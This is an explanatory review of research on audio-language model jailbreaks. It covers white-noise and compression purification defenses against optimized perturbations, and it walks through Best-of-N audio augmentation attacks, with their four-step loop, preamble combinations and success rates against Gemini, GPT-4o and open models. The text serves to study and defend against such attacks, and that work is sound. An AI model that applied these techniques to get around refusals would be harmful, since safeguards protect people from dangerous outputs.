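# Random audio changes as a jailbreak defense and as a jailbreak attack

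## What do voice models hear, and what counts as an audio augmentation?

An audio-language model is a language model that takes sound itself as input, not just a transcript. Many voice assistants, phone agents and spoken chatbot modes now run on these models. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and other people look for recordings that get past these refusals. An audio augmentation is a change to a recording that leaves its words intelligible, such as a shift in speed, pitch or volume, or added noise or music. Speech engineers have long used augmentations in training to make their systems more robust. Security researchers now use the same changes both to defend models against hostile recordings and to attack them.

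### From sound to answer

A microphone turns air pressure into a long list of numbers called the waveform. A voice model usually processes the waveform with three components, which the survey *Towards General Auditory Intelligence* (2025) lists as an audio encoder, an adapter and a language model. *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives enough figures to follow a request all the way through one current system.

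For a four-second spoken question, the software resamples the recording to 16,000 numbers per second, or 64,000 in all, and computes a spectrogram, a grid showing how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. A 25-millisecond window moves along the waveform in 10-millisecond steps, and at each step the software measures the energy in 128 frequency bands, spaced roughly as human hearing spaces them (the "mel" scale). Four seconds of audio therefore produce about 400 columns of 128 numbers. *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Vieting, Kannen and colleagues, 2025) describes computing a similar grid by taking a Fourier transform, which splits a sound into its frequencies, squaring the magnitudes, regrouping them into mel bands, and then applying a logarithm and a normalization. The spectrogram already omits some information about the waveform.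 For instance, reversing the sign of every sample in a recording yields exactly the same spectrogram.

The audio encoder, a neural network, then compresses every 16 columns into one frame. The four-second question becomes 25 frames, each a vector of numbers representing about 160 milliseconds of sound. The adapter is a smaller network that maps these frames into the space of vectors the language model uses for text. *FireRedAudio* (2026) and *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) both first train the adapter alone, on transcription, and keep the encoder and the language model frozen. The language model has processed only text until then, and this stage gives it speech in a form close to text. Some systems replace the continuous vectors with discrete audio tokens, symbols from a fixed list, which the language model processes much like words.

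The language model uses the combined sequence of sound and text to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025) describes this step for one such design. The software draws one token, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. In Qwen3.5-Omni, a second network turns the result into speech.

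The draw depends on a setting called sampling temperature, T. If the model assigns token *i* a score z_i, the software draws that token with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T). Suppose that at temperature 1 an answer has a 90% chance of opening with "Sorry" and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure". At temperature 0.5 the chances become about 99% and 1%, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token. However, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) found in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that commercial services at temperature 0 did not always return the same answer to the same input. They attributed this to rounding and to the spreading of computations over many machines.

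### What a transcript would leave out

In the older arrangement, which companies still sell, a speech recognizer transcribes the words, a text model answers them, and a synthesizer reads the answer aloud. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* recommends this chained pipeline when the operator wants to inspect the text between stages, for example to run policy checks before the text model responds. The guide also describes two alternatives: a single model that interprets the audio itself, and a live voice model that hands reasoning to a separate backend. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) names two problems with the early pipelines: recognition errors carry through to the answer, and non-verbal cues are lost in transcription.

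It is unclear how much more an audio-language model gets from the sound than it would from a transcript. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) compared three open audio-language models, item by item, with pipelines in which OpenAI's Whisper transcribed the speech and the same language model that the audio model contains answered from the transcript. On sorting news stories by topic, one of the three, Ultravox, agreed with its pipeline almost perfectly (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identity). Another, Qwen2-Audio, agreed much less with its pipeline on judging sentiment (0.54). Billa also found that the literal transcript emerged inside the language model's layers, and showed that the models depended on it.

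Tone of voice does reach the language model, though. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four models on recordings with the same words but different intonation or emotion. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, the language model's late layers contained enough information to identify the correct category. Yet in seven of the eleven, the models' answers relied less on the spoken cue than on the same cue written as text.

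*VocalGrad* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2026) tested the simpler task of judging whether a voice gets faster, higher, louder or noisier over the course of a clip. People were right 94.4% of the time, while the best of five models was right 51.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models may have scored poorly partly because they tend to repeat the same answer. In a follow-up with plain tones, two of them scored exactly 50.0% in every category, which is the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time. For volume and noise, the researchers could still recover the right answer from the models' inner layers. An augmentation such as a change in loudness can affect a model's reply even when the model fails to name the change, because it alters the numbers from which the model computes that reply.

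### The five augmentations

| Augmentation | What it does to the waveform | What it leaves intact |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Makes the recording shorter or longer | The words and their order; the pitch too, with some methods |
| Pitch | Moves the frequencies of the voice up or down together | The words and the duration |
| Volume | Multiplies every sample by one factor | Everything except loudness, until the peaks exceed the permitted range |
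| Background noise | Adds the samples of another sound, such as traffic or hiss | The speech underneath |
| Music | Adds the samples of a piece of music | The speech underneath |

"Speed" can refer to two different operations. Resampling changes duration and pitch together, like playing a record at the wrong speed. A tempo change cuts the sound into short overlapping pieces and moves them closer together or further apart, so the duration changes but the pitch doesn't. Vieting and colleagues distinguish the two, and combine them to shift pitch alone by changing the tempo and then resampling to the original length. Even a small speed change of either kind affects all later processing. Played 10% faster, the four-second question fills about 23 encoder frames instead of 25, and nearly every frame covers a different slice of the sentence.

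Changing the volume is a gentler augmentation. Engineers measure volume changes in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which an increase of 6 decibels roughly doubles every sample. Because the spectrogram uses a logarithm, multiplying the waveform by a constant only adds a constant to each cell, and normalization can remove much of that. But raising the volume too far causes clipping, where samples too large for the format are cut off at the maximum, which distorts the sound.

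For noise and music the quantity that matters is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the speech divided by the power of the added sound, again in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 × log₁₀ (speech power / noise power)

Suppose a recording of traffic has the same average power as a spoken question. Mixed as they are, the two stand at 0 decibels. To reach 10 decibels, the speech needs ten times the power of the traffic, so the engineer multiplies every traffic sample by about 0.32, the square root of one tenth. Higher numbers mean clearer speech, and negative numbers mean that the noise is stronger than the voice. (The appendix of Hughes and colleagues words the scale the other way round, with the noise dominating at the high end, which invites misreading.)

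Speech often remains intelligible at 0 decibels. When Billa mixed the babble of several talkers into speech at that level, the stronger transcribe-first pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that depended only on the words. Audio-language models lost more accuracy. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on judging sentiment, while the pipeline lost 2.6 points on the same task.

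What counts as "intact" also depends on the purpose. The clinical benchmark *SpeechDx* (2026) uses training copies at 90% to 110% of normal speed, but narrows the range to between 95% and 105% for recordings of people with and without COVID-19, because a larger change would spoil the breathing patterns. A request to a voice assistant has no such delicate content, so only its words have to stay intact.

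### Why speech systems already know these changes

Real recordings vary in all these ways, and recording every variation would cost too much, so engineers create the variations artificially. They alter each training clip at random and keep the correct answer fixed, which pushes the system toward giving the same output for every version. *Improving Code-Switching Speech Recognition with TTS Data Augmentation* (2026) describes speed changes as widely used, typically at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 times the original speed. In *Wav2Aug*, Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli (2026) applied two operations, chosen at random from a set of nine, to each batch of clips. When each operation was used alone, added noise cut errors the most. *SwiftF0* (2025) trains its pitch detector with a combination of volume shifts of up to 6 decibels in either direction and noise at 10 to 30 decibels.

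Training covers these changes unevenly. Wav2Aug's pool contains no music and no pitch shift on its own. When Vieting and colleagues tried pitch shifts of up to two semitones on telephone speech, the error rate with standard spectrogram features rose slightly, from 13.0% to 13.2%, while tempo changes lowered it to 12.6%. Published training recipes for large models include a related technique, masking, which blanks out random patches of the spectrogram. Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli note that Whisper and the audio-language model Qwen-Audio were trained with it, and the StepFun-Audio Team used it to train StepAudio 2.5 to transcribe. All of this training rewards models for getting the words, or some label, right when the audio is altered. None of these recipes trains models to refuse harmful requests under the same alterations.

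### Jailbreaks and how researchers count them

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request that its developers trained it to refuse. Audio-language models usually start from a text model that already has safety training. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JALMBench* that this training carries over only partly to speech. They gave 12 models 246 harmful requests without any attack, and the models usually refused, but on average they complied with 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones.

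The standard measure is the attack success rate: the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, write it as an average of yes-or-no verdicts over *n* requests. With up to N attempts at each request, it becomes

attack success rate at N = (1/n) × Σᵢ sᵢ(N)

where sᵢ(N) is 1 if any of the first N submissions of request *i* gets a harmful answer, and 0 otherwise. If a model answers 5 of 100 requests on the first try and another 40 at some point in the next 99 tries, its attack success rate is 5% at one attempt and 45% at a hundred. A figure without its N means very little.

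Studies also differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. Peng and colleagues had a language model grade each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and counted a 4 or a 5 as success. Hughes and colleagues also used a language model, but then read every response it flagged and counted those that gave relevant harmful information, even if it was incomplete. The percentages in the two papers are therefore not quite comparable.

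Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's internals and can compute gradients, which measure how much each output would change if an input number changed slightly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, as any customer of a commercial voice service can.

### A hidden signal or an open request

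An optimized perturbation is a small change to a waveform, computed against a particular model to force a chosen behavior. In the classic white-box form, the attacker picks an output and calculates whether nudging each of the 64,000 samples in our four-second clip up or down would make that output more likely. They adjust all the samples slightly and repeat, keeping the total change small enough that a listener notices little or nothing. The clip may carry an innocent sentence or a harmful one. In either case, the added signal gets past the refusal, though its pattern of sample values has no meaning to a human listener. An attacker can also compute the perturbation on an open model and try it on a closed one, with less certainty that it will work.

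A harmful request spoken openly is a different kind of threat. Anyone who plays the recording can hear the request, and an accurate transcript would show it. The attacker changes only the voice or the setting, for example by using another accent, an emotional tone or faster speech, or by adding background music. These changes don't require gradients, so black-box access is enough. Feng and colleagues divide such attacks into those that change how a speaker sounds and those that apply ordinary audio editing, and they treat optimized signals separately. For a defense built on random changes, the distinction that matters is between optimized signals and the other two groups, because an accent or a burst of music isn't calculated for a particular model.

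Purification tries to destroy a hidden hostile signal by altering the input before the model processes it. Best-of-N sampling submits up to N randomly augmented versions of one openly spoken request and succeeds if any of them gets a harmful answer.

Defenders have proposed randomly changing the speed, pitch and volume of hostile audio, and adding noise and music, to purify it before it reaches a voice model. Attackers repeatedly apply the same kinds of random changes to get answers to requests that the model refuses in unaltered audio. How can the same operations serve both purposes?

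## How are random audio changes supposed to clean a hostile recording?

Purification modestly changes the recording while keeping the words intelligible. The change should disrupt the attacker's optimized perturbation, which consists of thousands of tiny adjustments calculated to work together on one particular model. The model would then respond as if nobody had tampered with the audio, and refuse if the spoken request was harmful.

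### Why a small change might be enough

Take the four-second question again, with its 64,000 samples. Let m(x) be the model's margin in favor of refusing the recording x, for instance the score of "Sorry" minus the score of "Sure" as the first word of the answer. For a small perturbation δ,

m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₆₄₀₀₀δ₆₄₀₀₀

where gᵢ is the gradient of the margin for sample *i*. An attacker who knows the gradients gives each δᵢ the opposite sign to gᵢ, so every term lowers the margin. If all the gradients have size g and all the adjustments size ε, the margin falls by 64,000gε. Random noise of the same size has the right sign only half the time. Most of its terms cancel, and the typical total is √64,000 × gε, or about 253gε. In this simplified case the optimized perturbation is some 253 times as effective as equally loud noise.

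In the tests reported in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), a perturbation's alignment with the speech mattered much more than its loudness. These perturbations are meant to make speech systems get the words wrong, not to jailbreak them, but the method of computing them is similar. The paper reports word error rates, which count wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken and can exceed 100%. With the speech encoder HuBERT, the perturbation produced a word error rate of 192.8% at full strength and 59.1% at half strength. When the full-strength perturbation was shifted in time against the speech, the rate was only 13.9%, close to the 9.8% produced by random noise of the same energy.

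The formula doesn't explain why adding noise would help a defender. If the gradients stayed fixed, the noise would only add a small random term and leave the attacker's 64,000gε unchanged. Purification works only if the noise also changes the gradients, so that the attacker's signs no longer match them. That is plausible because neural networks are far from linear, but we need experiments to find out how large a change it takes.

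Added noise may help partly because the spectrogram uses a logarithm of the energy, so small additions change it a lot where the recording is nearly silent. If one cell of the spectrogram has a speech energy of 0.1 and the perturbation adds 1, the cell rises from 0.1 to 1.1, or 10.4 decibels. If the defender adds noise with an energy of 4 to the same cell, the perturbation raises it only from 4.1 to 5.1, or 0.9 decibels. In a cell of loud speech, with an energy of 1,000, neither addition makes much difference.

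By this reasoning, the five augmentations should differ in how well they clean a recording. Steady noise masks the perturbation throughout, while music would mask it only at the moments and frequencies it fills. Speed and pitch changes can alter which slice of sound lands in each encoder frame, or which frequencies land in each mel band. They can't move the perturbation relative to the speech, because the defender receives only the sum of the two and has to stretch or shift both together. Volume changes look least promising, because they scale the speech and the perturbation equally.

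### SpeechGuard

Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues (2024), in *SpeechGuard*, tried purification on voice models with about the simplest tool available: white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at all frequencies. They reasoned that a speech encoder tolerates random noise, while the noise can "drown out" the perturbation. Their software adds the noise to the incoming recording and runs the model once. (They call this a simplified form of randomized smoothing, which would take a vote over many noisy copies.)

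The Amazon team built four audio-language models by joining a speech encoder to an open language model, either Flan-T5 or Mistral, and trained them to refuse harmful spoken requests. Fifteen people read out 180 harmful questions, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. The team then attacked every recording that a model had handled safely. They used full access to the model to compute a perturbation that pushed its answer toward an agreeable opening. An attack counted as a success only if another language model, Claude 2.1, judged the answer both unsafe and relevant to the question.

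The defense was tested at four signal-to-noise ratios, where a lower number means more noise. These are the attack success rates:

| Model | No defense | 60 dB | 48 dB | 30 dB | 24 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 90.3% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Flan-T5, trained first on transcription | 90.9% | 8.1% | 4.4% | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Mistral, trained first on transcription | 93.8% | 2.9% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
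| Mistral, the same with extra safety training on text | 93.9% | 5.8% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

The noise in the 60-decibel column has a millionth of the speech's power, and few listeners would notice it, yet it stopped more than nine attacks in ten. The attacks' perturbations were fainter still, on average 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, so even the weakest noise had roughly two to six times their power.

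The attack's stopping rule probably helped the defense too. Peri and colleagues ended each attack as soon as the model gave an unsafe and relevant answer. That is a sensible way to find out how little an attacker needs, but the resulting perturbations only just work, so a slight disturbance can make the model refuse again.

As a baseline, the researchers also added white noise to the harmful recordings without any optimized perturbation. They tried each noise level three times per recording and counted a success if any of the three answers was unsafe and relevant. On their own four models, this worked for 0.3% to 7.3% of the recordings. On SpeechGPT, a public model, it worked for 20.3% at 30 decibels and 22.2% at 60. Perturbations optimized on two of the Flan-T5 models and then used on SpeechGPT worked less often, at 6.3% and 10.4%.

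These figures cover only the 158 of 360 recordings that SpeechGPT had originally handled safely. The researchers did not submit the unaltered recordings three more times as a control, so some of the successes may come from ordinary variation between answers. Even so, a fifth model gave harmful answers to recordings with the same hiss that had stopped optimized attacks on four others.

Peri and colleagues put 100 harmless spoken questions to three of the models and counted the useful answers. Mistral with extra safety training gave 81 without noise, 73 at 60 decibels and 69 at 30. The other Mistral model went from 79 to 70 and 71, and Flan-T5 from 42 to 35 and 30. The researchers describe the effect as not significant, but a loss of 7 to 12 useful answers per hundred questions seems considerable for a voice assistant. Flan-T5 lost more than a quarter of its useful answers at 30 decibels. The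 researchers didn't measure helpfulness at 48 or 24 decibels. With only 100 questions, the small differences between the results at 60 and 30 decibels mean little.

In the final test, the attacker computed the perturbation with the defense in place. The researchers ran this test on one model, the Flan-T5 version trained first on transcription, with noise at 24 decibels. The attack succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for perturbations computed without accounting for the defense. But the perturbations were also much louder, averaging 10 decibels below the speech instead of 60, which is 100,000 times as much power. The researchers also capped the length of the computation, and acknowledge that a longer one might succeed more often.

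The extra loudness would give away an attacker who plays the recording near somebody else's device, but it matters little to a customer who uploads the file to a voice service from their own account, because they have nobody to hide it from.

### Louder and sturdier attacks

Later attacks weren't all as delicate. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes one that starts from a harmless sentence, "How's the weather today?", and adds a perturbation that makes the model produce harmful text on a chosen subject. In a blind listening test, five people identified the spoken words correctly in all 66 clips, although the perturbation can be heard as distortion. Successful cleaning would leave the model with only the question about the weather, whereas in SpeechGuard it left a harmful question, so the defense still depended on the model's training to refuse.

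The researchers took finished attack recordings for 23 harmful requests and applied common transformations, without letting the attacker adjust anything afterwards. A language model graded the answers, which gave these attack success rates:

| Transformation | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Phi-4-Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 78.3% | 69.6% |
| Noise at 20 dB | 30.4% | 52.2% | 73.9% |
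| Noise at 10 dB | 34.8% | 26.1% | 65.2% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 13.0% | 17.4% | 43.5% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 65.2% | 69.6% | 56.5% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 26.1% | 34.8% | 69.6% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 26.1% | 39.1% | 60.9% |
| MP3, 32 kbps | 21.7% | 30.4% | 43.5% |

Each of the 23 requests counts for 4.3 percentage points, so the apparent rise for Phi-4 under mild noise comes from a single request. The larger differences are harder to dismiss. Noise at 20 decibels is stronger than anything in SpeechGuard, yet between 30% and 74% of these attacks survived it. Loudness is one likely reason. Another is that this attack continued until the model's answer closely matched a prepared harmful text, so noise had to weaken it more before it failed.

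No transformation worked equally well on all three models. MP3 compression, which discards detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, cut the attack's success rate on the smaller Qwen model by 61 points at 128 kbps but had no effect on Phi-4. AAC, another compression format, reduced success much less on the Qwen models at the same bit rate. Resampling to 8 kHz worked best overall. It preserves speed and pitch but removes all frequencies above 4 kHz, including any part of the perturbation in that range. These compression and resampling steps are not random, so an attacker can predict exactly what they will do.

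Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025), in *I am bad*, found an equally uneven picture on one model, SALMONN-7B. Their attack pairs a harmful typed request with an optimized sound. They took nine such sounds, with an average attack success rate of 30.0%, and degraded each in four ways:

- Silencing short segments lowered the average by 7.2 percentage points.
- A band-pass filter, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies, raised it by 1.5.
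- A denoising program lowered it by 9.4.
- Playing the sound through a loudspeaker and recording it with a phone lowered it by 17.2.

The effects varied widely between attacks. The filter raised one attack's success rate from 33.3% to 50.0%, and inserting short silences made three of the nine attacks more successful. Re-recording was the only degradation that weakened all nine, perhaps because a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone alter the sound in many ways at once. It is also the only one that a voice service can't easily reproduce in software. As in SpeechGuard, unoptimized noise sometimes worked as an attack by itself, leading the model to answer 8% of the requests it otherwise declined.

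How fragile an optimized perturbation is depends partly on how the attacker computed it. When Peri and colleagues moved perturbations from the recordings they were made for to other questions, even the best of ten tries succeeded only 5.1% to 8.2% of the time. They had to cut or repeat the perturbations to fit, which probably lowered the success rate. Gupta and colleagues computed a one-second burst of noise on four recordings at once and placed it in front of a fifth, where it succeeded 28.3% of the time on average.

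The content of the perturbation may matter as well. In several of their attacks with no limit on audibility, Whisper transcribed the altered audio as hostile sentences in the first person. Such a perturbation has features that an encoder treats as speech, so a defense designed to preserve speech could preserve those features too. This can't be the whole explanation, because the quieter attacks left the transcripts unchanged.

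Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, tested three defenses: MP3, AAC and added white noise, which they call audio turbulence. Noise reduced their jailbreaks the most, but over 20% of the harmful requests still succeeded under each defense. A request counted as a success if any of ten trials worked, so this figure isn't comparable with the single-run figures in SpeechGuard. The paper's "weak adversary" attacks kept a success rate above 90% under every defense, but they only made a model reply to a harmless question with a fixed rude refusal. Forcing one known phrase is much easier than extracting harmful instructions, and the researchers found that some of their spoken commands did it without any perturbation for purification to remove.

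Attackers can also optimize a perturbation to survive transformations they know about in advance, as Chen and colleagues did for room echoes.

### What cleaning costs ordinary speech

A defender could add more noise until the model can no longer follow the words. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) measured how much noise it takes to reach that point with Qwen2-Audio, using clear recordings, more difficult ones and a set of general questions about audio. A language model graded the answers to the questions from 1 to 10.

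| Treatment | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, difficult speech | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.64% | 5.25% | 6.77 |
| Denoising program | 3.40% | 6.80% | 6.28 |
| White noise, lowest level | 7.25% | 21.30% | 5.96 |
| White noise, middle level | 15.56% | 40.64% | 5.47 |
| White noise, highest level | 27.88% | 58.10% | 5.25 |

Even the lowest level quadrupled the errors on difficult speech. But SpeechGuard used different noise levels. The lowest level here is about 2% of the largest value a sample can take. If the speech averaged 5% of that value, the signal-to-noise ratio would be 13 decibels or less, far noisier than SpeechGuard's 24 to 60 decibels. The table shows that heavy noise greatly increases errors, but not whether light noise would.

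Denoising did much better in this experiment. Qwen2-Audio avoided a harmful answer on 20.5% of the attacked recordings without a defense and on 99.2% with the denoising program. The scoring somewhat overstates the defense's success because it searched the answers for tell-tale phrases, so a meaningless or irrelevant reply could count as safe. The attacks were also finished before the defense was added. On SALMONN-7B, denoising reduced the average attack success by less than a third, which suggests that the outcome depends heavily on the attack and the model.

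Djanibekov and colleagues used these treatments as baselines for activation patching, a method that works inside the model. It finds the internal units that react most strongly to the perturbation and replaces their values with values from a cleaner copy of the recording. Patching 5% of the language model's units left answer quality essentially unchanged at 6.80, and the team reports defense success of up to 99%. But the safety tests took the replacement values from the original recording, before the attack. A real defender never has that recording and would need a denoised copy, as the team used when measuring answer quality. The method also triples the computation.

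In the same study, random noise used as an attack produced no harmful answers from Qwen2-Audio or LLaMA-Omni. Together with the 20% on SpeechGPT and the 8% on SALMONN-7B, these results suggest that the side effect of noise varies greatly between models.

### Speed and pitch

Only Zhang and colleagues tested changes of speed and pitch, and they did so against perturbations that scramble transcription. These perturbations came from their own attack, T-SemAttack, and two earlier ones, E2E-VGuard and AudioShield. The researchers applied several treatments to English recordings and measured the word error rate of a speech recognizer, VibeVoice-ASR. They label one treatment only as "PS", apparently short for pitch shift.

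| Recording | Untreated | Resampling | PS | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech with random noise | 3.9% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 57.5% |
| E2E-VGuard | 26.6% | 13.8% | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| AudioShield | 51.3% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 61.5% |
| T-SemAttack | 103.9% | 55.8% | 70.6% | 89.9% |

The apparent pitch shift works as intended against the two earlier attacks, removing between 60% and 75% of the errors without making merely noisy speech harder to recognize. Against T-SemAttack, it removes about a third of the errors, and most of the words are still wrong. Resampling works somewhat better against T-SemAttack but slightly worsens recognition of noisy speech.

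The speed column is almost useless as evidence about purification, because the treatment damaged the speech itself, whatever it did to the perturbations. It ruined more than half the words even in recordings with only random noise added. The small speed changes common in training are unlikely to cause that much damage, so the change tested here was probably drastic.

The strongest treatment in the study was AudioPure, which uses a generative model to rebuild the recording. It brought T-SemAttack down to 21.6%, though it raised the error rate on noisy speech to 8.7%.

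It is unclear how these numbers would carry over to jailbreaks, and none of these studies checked. Random changes might disrupt a jailbreak more than a scrambling attack, because a jailbreak has to steer the model toward a particular kind of answer, while any wrong encoder output is enough for a scrambling attack.

### Which of the five changes have researchers tested?

Noise has by far the most evidence. Four of the six studies used it against optimized jailbreaks, but mostly as white noise, and none of them tried recordings of traffic or conversation. The only evidence on speed and pitch comes from the transcription results. None of the six studies tested volume changes or added music as a defense. Gupta and colleagues and Chen and colleagues hid working perturbations inside music, but they computed those perturbations with the music already there, so their results aren't evidence of what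 would happen if a defender added music afterwards.

The studies also tested one change at a time. A defense that applies several of the five changes, chosen at random for each recording, might disturb a perturbation more thoroughly than white noise does, or it might mainly damage the speech further. The experiments didn't measure how often attacks would succeed against such a defense or how many harmless requests it would spoil.

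## How does repeated sampling of the same changes produce jailbreaks?

A defender who purifies a recording alters it once and hopes the model then refuses, but an attacker can make the same kinds of alteration thousands of times and needs the model to answer only one version. In the earlier SpeechGuard experiments, plain hiss was enough to get some harmful answers from SpeechGPT. Best-of-N sampling uses this effect deliberately. Hughes and colleagues discovered the method while looking for weaknesses in voice models, then found that it also works with typed text and images of text.

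### The loop

The attacker starts with a recording of a plainly spoken harmful request and a limit, N, on the number of attempts. They then repeat four steps:

1. Augment: software draws fresh random numbers and alters the original recording accordingly.
2. Submit: the attacker sends the altered recording to the model.
3. Grade: a second language model judges whether the answer is harmful.
4. Stop or repeat: if the answer is harmful, the attacker keeps it and stops. If not, they go back to the first step, unless they have used up all N attempts.

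Each attempt starts from the original recording, and a refusal does not affect which random changes are applied next. The attacker does not need to know why a particular version might work, but may need a great many attempts.

Grading is difficult because an answer can seem harmful when it only repeats the request, and even rare grading errors will occur over thousands of attempts. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, it will flag about seven in 7,200 attempts at a request, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

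Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as the grader and excluded very short answers and answers that barely differed from the request. When they read a flagged answer and found it harmless, they counted the request as a failure, even though sampling had already stopped and a later attempt might have worked. Such grading errors therefore make their success rates too low.

### Up to 7,200 attempts on four voice models

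The researchers published the experiment in December 2024 and presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. They took 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and had people read them aloud. Each attempt changed the speed, pitch and volume of the recording and mixed in noise, music and background speech. The three background recordings were always the same, and only their loudness varied.

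The targets were two Gemini models, the GPT-4o Realtime service behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, and DiVA, an open model built on Llama 3 8B. The table gives their attack success rates at 7,200 attempts, next to the results of a similar attack that randomly misspelled and capitalized typed requests:

| Model | Spoken requests | Typed requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61% |
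| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% |
| DiVA | 87% | not tested |

The paper's introduction gives 72% for spoken requests to GPT-4o. Speech worked better than text on the Gemini models and worse on GPT-4o, but OpenAI served the spoken and typed versions of GPT-4o separately, so they may have had different safeguards.

These figures are probably higher because the researchers switched off Google's optional safety filter, as they expected an attacker would, and counted incomplete answers as successes. They say most of the successful answers were comprehensive, however. The figures are averages over 100 simulated runs, which the researchers made by resampling the recorded outcomes of their attempts.

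All four are 2024 models, so we can't tell from the table how vulnerable a current voice product would be. According to the NeurIPS abstract, the method also worked against reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, but the abstract doesn't mention newer voice models.

### How much do the random changes contribute?

These success rates could be high because the altered audio weakens refusals, or because the attacker asks so many times. Hughes and colleagues ran several experiments that help separate these explanations.

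They first applied one augmentation at a time, at many different strengths, to requests in a synthetic voice. The best single augmentation raised the attack success rate by only about 5 percentage points on any model. Very fast speech brought it close to zero, probably because the models could no longer follow the words, and background speech rarely helped. Changing the speaker's accent or tone of voice also added at most 5 points on the Gemini models. (For GPT-4o, limits on the use of the service meant that the researchers could test only 74 of the 159 requests.)

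Combining the augmentations didn't help much either when every request got the same combination. The researchers tried 480 random combinations, and none worked on more than 4% of the requests on either Gemini model.

They also looked for a single combination of audio changes that would jailbreak most requests on the first attempt. The best one they built by hand worked on 5% of requests with Gemini Flash and 8% with Gemini Pro. An automated search found combinations that did better on the requests used in the search, but the improvement disappeared on new requests. An evolutionary algorithm made no consistent progress. The high success rates therefore depend on trying many combinations on each request, because one that works for one request usually fails for the others.

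Repeated attempts could also succeed without any audio changes, because the models' answers vary at a sampling temperature of 1. The researchers therefore submitted each unaltered recording 500 times and compared the results with 500 augmented attempts. The success rate with augmentation was 3 times as high on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as high on Gemini Pro.

These ratios hold only for 500 attempts. The researchers didn't run the control for all 7,200, so we don't know how close plain repetition would have come to the 59% and 71% success rates. The ratio must fall below 3 once plain repetition succeeds more than a third of the time, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

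In another test on Gemini Flash, the researchers used the same augmentation for all 480 attempts instead of drawing a new one each time. The success rate still rose, but much more slowly. This is good evidence that varying the augmentation helps the attack, beyond any effect of the audio being unusual. Six kinds of augmentation also worked better than four, and a moderate amount of variation worked better than either more or less.

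The attack's success also depends on the model's random sampling. At temperature 0 the attack still worked on every model, but its success rate fell more for audio than for text or images. Hughes and colleagues suspect that the services filter incoming audio heavily, which would remove some of the variation and make success depend more on the model's sampling. Luck plays a part, since an audio file that had worked once worked again only 15% of the time on average.

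Best-of-N sampling can be combined with other attacks. The researchers used a language model to write and refine a spoken preamble that made the Gemini models less likely to refuse, then applied the random changes to the preamble and the request together. At 6,000 attempts, adding the preamble raised the success rate from 59% to 87% on Gemini Pro and from 70% to 94% on Gemini Flash. The combined attack needed only 31 attempts on Pro and 24 on Flash to match the success rate the original attack reached in 6,000. Much of the gain comes from the preamble itself. Without random changes, the best preambles worked on 34.0% of requests with Pro and 76.7% with Flash.

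### Twenty attempts on ten open models

Few attackers would send 7,200 recordings for one question. Feng and colleagues allowed only 20 attempts, and tested ten open models on 100 harmful requests spoken in a synthetic voice. They compared two versions of best-of-N sampling. One altered the waveform with changes in speed, pitch and volume, and with noise, echoes, filters, compression and added silence, but no music. The other used a speech synthesizer to repeat the request with a different language, accent, emotion, age, gender or pace.

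| Model | One plain request | 20 waveform versions | 20 voice versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 62% | 55% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1% | 3% | 32% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat 8B | 0% | 3% | 44% |
| MiDashengLM 7B | 13% | 37% | 60% |
| MOSS-Audio 4B | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| MOSS-Audio 8B | 7% | 34% | 59% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 13% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 6% | 24% | 53% |
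| Voxtral Small 24B | 19% | 40% | 66% |
| Average | 7.1% | 22.3% | 45.8% |

Waveform changes tripled the average success rate, but the increase varied widely between models. Audio Flamingo 3 answered 40 more requests out of 100, while four of the ten models answered at most five more, including Qwen3-Omni, which answered one more.

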